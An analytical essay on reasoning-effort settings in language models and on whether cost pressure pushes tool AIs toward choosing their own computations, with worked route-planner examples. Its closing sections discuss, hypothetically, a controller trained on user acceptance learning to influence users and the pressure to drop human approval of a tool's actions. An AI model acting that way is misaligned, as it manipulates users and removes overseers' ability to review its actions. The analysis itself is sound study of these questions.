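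*Claude Adaptive Thinking*, a set of unsigned notes from Knowledge Space, claims that Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium on 3 March 2026 without announcing it, and that an employee later confirmed the change. The notes are weak evidence that this happened. But users would find such a change hard to identify, because a lower default and a worse model both produce worse answers.

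A provider can also choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each message either to a fast model or to one that reasoned before answering. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users complained, and within a week OpenAI let them choose between automatic routing, fast answers and longer thinking.

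### What extra effort buys

The table shows how Grok 4.6 performed at each level. The index scores, costs and token counts come from *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. They are for version 4.3 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, according to its *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last column, from ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026), gives the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples.

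| Effort | Index score | Cost per task | Reasoning tokens per task | All output tokens per task | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | $0.48 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 27.6% |
| Medium | 43 | $1.50 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 61.3% |
| High | 44 | $1.86 | 19,000 | 36,000 | 65.1% |
| Xhigh | 44 | $2.32 | 20,000 | 38,000 | 67.1% |

The return on each extra dollar falls after medium. Going from low to medium adds 8 index points for $1.02, or about 8 points per dollar. Going from medium to high adds 1 point for 36 cents, or about 3 points per dollar, and going from high to xhigh adds nothing for another 46 cents. The scores are rounded, but rounding can't explain the fall, because the first step must have added at least 7 points and the second at most 2. Rounding could still hide a small gain at xhigh.

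Suppose a developer would pay v for one more index point on a task. The best level is the one with the highest value of

v × score − cost.

The best choice is low if v is below about 13 cents, medium if v is between 13 and 36 cents, and high if v is above 36 cents. At these scores, xhigh is never the best choice, whatever the value of v.

The average over ten tests can hide differences between tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4.6 still scored two percentage points higher at xhigh than at high. On the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 87.5 per cent at medium and 87.0 per cent at both high and xhigh.

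Reasoning accounted for a small part of the cost. At Grok 4.6's price of $6 per million output tokens, the 36,000 tokens used at the high level cost about 22 cents of the $1.86 total. Most of the rest probably went on input, because a model that works in many steps rereads its earlier steps each time. Going from high to xhigh adds about a cent's worth of output but 46 cents to the total, which suggests that the model took more steps. A developer who counts only reasoning tokens would greatly underestimate the cost of a higher level.

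Higher effort improved Claude Opus 5's results more clearly on AA-Briefcase, a test that scores work for correctness, analysis and presentation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports ratings of 1470 at medium effort and 1720 at max, on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 250-point gap means the stronger player should win about 81 per cent of the time. The next table combines the costs with the times and turns from Artificial Analysis (2026), where a turn is one round of the model's work.

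| Effort | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Xhigh | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Max | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

These figures don't show whether the return per dollar fell, because they don't include the exact rating at high or the cost at medium. Opus 5 at high scored above 1574, the rating of Anthropic's Fable 5, so going from medium to high added more than 104 points. If max had the highest rating, going from high to max added less than 146 points for $7.38.

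Switching models can also be a better use of money than raising the effort. On the same test, Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task, more than twice as much as Opus 5 at high effort, and scored lower.

Anthropic advises caution about max, the top setting. It says that max on Fable 5.2 is slower than xhigh and costs more, "often for only a small gain", and it warns that max on Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking on some tasks.

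### Whose cost counts?

The cost of computation, c, is different for the provider and the user. Suppose 10,000 more tokens would take almost three minutes to write. The provider spends 2 cents producing them and charges 6 cents, and the user would pay 3 cents to avoid the wait.

| Who bears the cost | Cost of 10,000 more tokens |
|---|---|
| A user who pays per token | 6 + 3 = 9 cents |
| A subscriber at a flat price | 3 cents |
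| The provider, when serving the subscriber | 2 cents |
| The provider, when charging per token | 2 − 6 = −4 cents, a profit |
| User and provider together | 2 + 3 = 5 cents |

If the tokens add 4 cents of value to the answer, the subscriber wants them, even though producing them and waiting for them costs more than that. A user who pays per token doesn't want them even when they add 7 cents, although the user and provider together would gain 2 cents. This joint gain leaves out the 6-cent charge because the user pays it to the provider.

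Usage limits give subscribers a reason to economise. Near the limit, tokens used on one question may leave too few for another, so c rises as the limit approaches. Anthropic raised the limits when it raised Claude Code's default, so this part of subscribers' c rose less than it otherwise would have, and Anthropic took on more of the cost of the extra tokens.

A provider that charges per token earns more when its model reasons longer, and its customers can't easily check whether the reasoning was useful. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output but doesn't show them to developers. Google shows at most a summary and charges for the full text. Providers therefore have a motive for long reasoning, but they may not act on it. Anthropic lowered the default on Opus 5.5, giving up some revenue from every request that would otherwise have used more tokens. Competition also limits the motive, since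 developers can compare the cost per task and switch to another provider.

The developer and the person who reads the answer may disagree too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents effort as a way for customers to get better results or to conserve tokens. But the customer is often a developer, who pays for the tokens, while the developer's users wait for the answers and are affected by the mistakes. Anthropic notes that in long agent tasks, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. If the developer of a route planner chose low effort, they would save money on every request, but the planner might skip a check for closures and send a driver to a closed bridge.

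### User control or self-direction?

An effort level works like a rough value of c, the penalty for each token used. According to Anthropic, the max level is meant to get the best result regardless of token cost, which corresponds to a penalty of zero. Lower levels make the model behave as if the penalty were higher. But the providers don't assign a penalty to any level or claim that their models calculate with one.

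Developers who raised the reasoning level on Grok 4.6 from low to xhigh increased the average number of reasoning tokens about tenfold. The complexity of the problem can have an even larger effect, since OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens depending on it. These figures come from different models, but they suggest that a developer who sets a level still leaves the model to decide much of how long it reasons about a particular question.

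A model that sets its own thinking budget and only returns answers is a self-directing tool. But providers describe their models as adapting to complexity, which isn't the same as estimating what more reasoning is worth. The model also can't take the stakes into account unless someone states them or they are clear from the request.

Developers can make up for some of this by choosing a level for each request. A route planner could use a low level for a trip to the shops and a high one for a drive to the airport. Its software would then act as a metalevel controller outside the model. Some Claude models allow a different level for each message in a conversation. On other models, changing the level can force the provider to process the earlier conversation again instead of reusing stored work, which adds to the bill. For those models, Anthropic advises developers to choose one level at the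 start of a long session and keep it.

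## Does cost pressure imply that a tool should choose its own computations?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools give better answers when they choose how to compute, and that markets will reward the tools that do. The argument about choosing computations depends on five premises.

1. Computation uses time, money or energy. This is an empirical claim, and it is true of nearly every system, although the amount can be too small to matter.
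2. The value of a computation varies from one input to the next. This depends on the task.
3. The tool can detect the variation cheaply. This is empirical, and developers have to test it for each system.
4. A tool that acts on what it detects does better than the best fixed policy, even after paying for the detection. Part of this is a theorem, since free information can't make an ideal reasoner worse off on average. Whether a real controller gains anything is an empirical question.
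5. Competition rewards the gain. This is an empirical claim about markets.

Cost pressure by itself supports only the claims that computing is expensive and that competition rewards savings. Russell and Subramanian's single-procedure theorems show that when each method performs equally well on every input, the expense of computing alone does little to support letting a tool choose its own computations. A tool may also fail to detect which method suits an input. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that controlling reasoning is impractical when deciding how to control it is too complex.

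The premise about competition also supports a prediction that a design will win in the market better than it supports a recommendation that developers choose that design. Karnofsky considered the related claim that people would build agents to outrace rival teams. He replied that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the right response would be security measures to stop them.

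### Sorting easy requests from hard ones

Suppose a route planner has two methods. The fast one takes one second and finds a good route for 95 per cent of easy requests but 50 per cent of hard ones. The slow one takes ten seconds and finds a good route for 95 per cent of both. A good route is worth 1, and each second of computing subtracts 0.03.

The fast method is worth 0.92 on an easy request and 0.47 on a hard one, while the slow method is worth 0.65 on either. If half of the requests are easy, always using the fast method averages 0.695 and always using the slow one averages 0.65. A planner that could instantly and perfectly sort the requests, and use the better method for each, would average 0.785.

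Sorting therefore gains 0.09 over the better of the two fixed rules, and three seconds of computing subtracts the same amount. If sorting takes longer than three seconds, the planner should use the fast method for everything. This limit has the same form as Hay and colleagues' bound on the average number of computations, which is the value of perfect information divided by the amount subtracted for each computation.

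If 90 per cent of requests are easy, the fast method alone is worth 0.875 and perfect sorting 0.893, so sorting improves on the fast method only if it takes less than 0.6 seconds. This limit is highest, at 3.6 seconds, when 60 per cent of requests are hard, because the two fixed rules are then equally good. It falls to zero if all requests are of the same kind.

More cost pressure doesn't always strengthen the case for sorting. The table shows the earlier planner, with half of its requests easy, at different costs per second.

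| Cost per second | Always fast | Always slow | Perfect free sorting | Longest worthwhile sorting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.715 | 0.850 | 0.895 | 4.5 seconds |
| 0.02 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.840 | 4.5 seconds |
| 0.03 | 0.695 | 0.650 | 0.785 | 3 seconds |
| 0.04 | 0.685 | 0.550 | 0.730 | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0.675 | none |

When the penalty for computing time is small, the planner loses little by using the slow method for every request. At a penalty of 0.05 a second, the slow method's nine extra seconds subtract 0.45, which cancels its gain on a hard request. At that penalty or above, the planner can use the fast method for every request and gains nothing by sorting them. The benefit of sorting is greatest at an intermediate penalty of 0.025 a second.

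Running the fast method can sometimes show which requests are hard, for example because its traffic estimates contradict each other. If so, the planner can run the fast method on every request and add the slow one for the hard ones. Only the hard requests then take an extra second, so the average is 0.77 when half the requests are easy and 0.89 when 90 per cent are.

### Testing the superset proof

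Gwern's short proof relies on the agent having all of the tool's options and more. Similarly, a planner that sorts its requests could always use the fast method and match the fixed planner.

A planner that sorts requests can do worse than the fixed planner, even though it has all the same options. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests are easy, and the planner has a sorter that takes no time and is right nine times in ten. The sorter correctly labels nine of the ten hard requests, and the slow method gains 0.18 on each. It also mislabels nine easy requests as hard, and the slow method loses 0.27 on each of those. The average falls from 0.875 to 0.867.

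An ideal chooser would avoid the loss by ignoring the "hard" label. The slow method is worth running only if a request is more than 60 per cent likely to be hard, and only half of the requests labelled hard really are. If half of all requests were hard, the same sorter would be very useful, because nine in ten of its "hard" labels would be correct. A controller therefore needs to know how common hard requests are and have a good test for them.

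Choosing a computation takes computation, even when the choice is accurate. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that weighing a policy's utility against the resources needed to evaluate it should also carry a penalty. The maximum in the superset proof omits this penalty, which is why the planner with half easy requests can do worse by sorting them perfectly if the sorting takes more than three seconds.

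The inequality does hold for a designer who compares finished programs and counts the time that each controller uses. But the best program in the larger set may be one without a controller, so the proof gives designers a reason to consider controllers but doesn't show that they should install one.

Adding methods to choose from can also take more time than it saves. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), Milli, Lieder and Griffiths calculated how many decision systems an agent with limited resources should have. The best number depended on how much the environment varied and how much of those resources metareasoning used. Where two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, like the planner's two methods. Their later paper, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, used this trade-off to suggest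 why people might have both a quick and a deliberate way of thinking.

One of Gwern's own examples, from queueing theory, suggests that a small amount of choice may be enough. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, instead of a single random queue, greatly reduces the longest expected delay. Comparing three or more queues adds much less benefit.

### When more computation lowers the score

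In the planner example, running the slow method wastes time at worst. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, found that extra computation can also make the result worse. They tested three language models, with about four to eight billion parameters, as agents in six environments. In four of these, the extra computation was a simulation. Before acting, the agent tried each of five possible actions five times in a copy of the environment, looking three steps ahead, and then carried out the action with the highest average score.

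In one environment, a game called Plancraft about crafting items from raw materials, the model Qwen3-4B succeeded in 29.8 per cent of tasks without rehearsing and in 22.8 per cent when it rehearsed at every step, which used six times as many tokens.

For example, suppose the model's own choice of action succeeds 30 per cent of the time and each of the four alternatives succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the rehearsal scores are pure noise, each of the five actions is equally likely to score highest, and the success rate falls to 22 per cent.

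In Russell and Wefald's theory, a computation can't have negative value, leaving aside the resources it uses, because the reasoner can disregard the result. Li and colleagues argue that their agents can't disregard it, because the rehearsal determines the action and the agent has no separate way of judging whether the rehearsal was any good. The finding shows that developers can't assume extra computation is harmless in a real system. It is consistent with the theory, which assumes a coherent reasoner. Such a reasoner would have kept its original choice if it knew how unreliable the scores were.

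Many systems decide when to compute more by measuring how uncertain the model is. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between this uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation could be positive or negative. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, it was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. They suggest that uncertainty has two sources. A route planner may be uncertain which of two familiar roads is quicker, in which case simulating both will help. It may also be uncertain because its map lacks a new housing estate, which more simulation can't add.

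They therefore trained a separate controller for each model and environment. In 50 practice episodes, it rehearsed at randomly chosen steps and recorded whether the rehearsed action did better than the original one. They then fitted a simple formula to predict this from features such as the number of steps taken so far. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows the rate if a designer instead had the model rehearse at every step in randomly chosen tasks and never in the others, using as many tokens as the controller.

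| Environment | Never rehearse | Always rehearse | Learned controller | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.2% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| HotpotQA (research questions) | 49.0% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 84.0% |
| TWExpress (household text game) | 67.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 89.9% |
| APPS (programming) | 60.5% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Plancraft | 29.8% | 22.8% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

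In WebShop the controller did as well as constant rehearsal with fewer than half the tokens, which is strong evidence that choosing computations can be worthwhile. In programming it was hardly better than the random mix. In Plancraft a designer's rule of never rehearsing beat the controller by 6.5 percentage points. Gwern's proof assumes that an agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and here 50 episodes were not enough. The table omits FEVER because the paper gives two figures for constant rehearsal, but the controller did worse than the random mix on either figure.

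Li and colleagues also reversed the learned formula, so that the controller rehearsed where it predicted the least benefit. Its success rate fell by 23 to 37 percentage points in WebShop, FEVER and HotpotQA. In FEVER it scored 13.0 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent without rehearsals. In HotpotQA and WebShop it did better than never rehearsing, although Li and colleagues describe a reversed controller as worse than no extra computation.

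The rehearsals also ran in an exact copy of the environment and used its real scoring function, an advantage that many tools lack. Larger models might gain more from rehearsing, or be better at deciding when to rehearse.

### Designer, user or controller

The designer knows how the methods perform on typical requests, the user knows how much the wait matters, and a run-time controller can examine each request.

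Suppose half of the planner's drivers are relaxed and lose 0.01 for each second of waiting, while the other half are in a hurry and lose 0.06. Half of each group's requests are easy. The table assumes that sorting is perfect and takes no time.

| Who chooses the method | Relaxed driver | Hurried driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: always fast | 0.715 | 0.665 | 0.690 |
| User: a fast or slow setting | 0.850 | 0.665 | 0.758 |
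| Controller: sorts requests, assumes 0.035 a second for everyone | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.758 |
| User states the cost, controller sorts | 0.895 | 0.665 | 0.780 |

With these numbers, the user's knowledge of the wait happens to help exactly as much as the controller's knowledge of the request. If sorting takes any time, the user's setting does better than the controller alone. Using both works best. A hurried driver's setting turns sorting off, while a relaxed driver's setting lets the planner sort for up to four and a half seconds.

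The user's setting helps only if people change it. Otherwise it is a fixed rule made by the designer. Gwern quotes Jeff Dean of Google, who noted that many programs have huge numbers of such options, which people usually leave at their defaults. Dean proposed letting software learn them.

A controller is more useful when conditions change quickly. Suppose the cost is again 0.03 a second, and that 10 per cent of requests are hard on clear days and 90 per cent on snowy days, with both kinds of day equally common. The best single method is worth 0.695 on average, and perfect sorting is worth 0.785. A designer or user who can see the weather can use the fast method on clear days and the slow one on snowy days. This gives 0.7625, or three-quarters of the gain, without examining any request. A controller is then worth adding only if it sorts in less than 0.75 seconds. If difficulty instead changes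 from one request to the next with no outward sign, a daily setting doesn't help, and the limit is again three seconds.

But a change in conditions can also change what the controller's signals mean. Li and colleagues suggest retraining the controller every 30 episodes on fresh random trials when the environment drifts. Some of those trials will lower the score, so Li and colleagues recommend skipping the retraining where conditions are stable.

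A fixed rule is better when the time or the bill must be predictable. The fast method always takes one second, whereas a planner that chooses between the fast and slow methods may take one second or ten. If the driver needs an answer within five seconds, the slow method is useless, however well the planner chooses.

Unpredictable running times also delay other people's requests. Suppose that one computer answers requests in the order they come in, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of r per second. By a standard formula of queueing theory, the average wait before a request starts is

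r·E[S²] / (2(1 − r·E[S])),

where S is the computing time for a request. With one request every ten seconds on average, the wait is 0.06 seconds if the planner always uses the fast method. If it sorts, and uses the slow method for the hard half, the wait is 5.6 seconds. At 0.03 a second, the longer wait subtracts about 0.17, which is almost twice what sorting gains. A controller that also took account of the queue could reserve the slow method for quiet periods, which a fixed rule can't do unless the designer knows when those will be.

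Before building a controller, a designer can estimate the possible gain by running both methods on a sample of requests and calculating how much sending each request to the right method would add. If that gain is small, no controller is worth building. The metareasoning gap is a similar measure for agents that plan as they act.

### Is a self-directing tool still a tool?

A planner that sorts its requests is still a tool by Karnofsky's test, as long as it only shows the driver a route.

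The best argument for Gwern's answer is that this line is hard to maintain. He argues that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that an algorithm can do more with each layer it models and controls. A route planner that chooses its own searches would benefit from choosing its own data too. Even without taking any further step, it changes the traffic, because so many drivers follow such directions.

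The person's decision may also become a formality. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A driver who has stopped checking directions still decides in Karnofsky's sense, but the decision no longer protects against a bad route.

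*Learning to select computations* models the metalevel controller as an agent, but its actions change only the system's beliefs. If the tool returns its answer to a person, that person can still refuse it.

The online essay *Tools versus agents* illustrates why it matters that a tool doesn't act on its own plans. An AI asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher. A tool would display both, and the user would reject the first. A controller that decided how long to work on each plan would still let the user choose which one to carry out.

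Letting the tool choose its own computations would, however, affect which plans the user sees. If it stopped after finding one plan, the user could reject that plan but would have no other to choose. Fixed rules also limit the list, since a planner that always scores two hundred routes never shows the others, but a controller selects according to an objective. If the objective penalises only driving time and computation, it doesn't reward routes that merely look attractive. If developers instead train the controller on how often drivers accept its suggestions, it may learn to stop as soon as it finds an appealing route, even when a little more searching would find a faster one. The planner would still pass Karnofsky's test, but its training would reward influencing the user, and he expected tools to be safe partly because they have no reason to do that.

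A self-directing tool is most likely to become an agent when it gathers data. Karnofsky would have people review a tool's proposals for collecting data, but he accepts that they could gradually skip some reviews once the steps had proved to work as intended. The pressure to skip reviews can be greater than the pressure to sort requests. If an approval takes twenty seconds while the driver waits, it subtracts 0.6 at the planner's rate of 0.03 a second, whereas perfect sorting adds at most about 0.11. Unlike adding a sorter, removing the approval step lets the planner act on the world without human approval.
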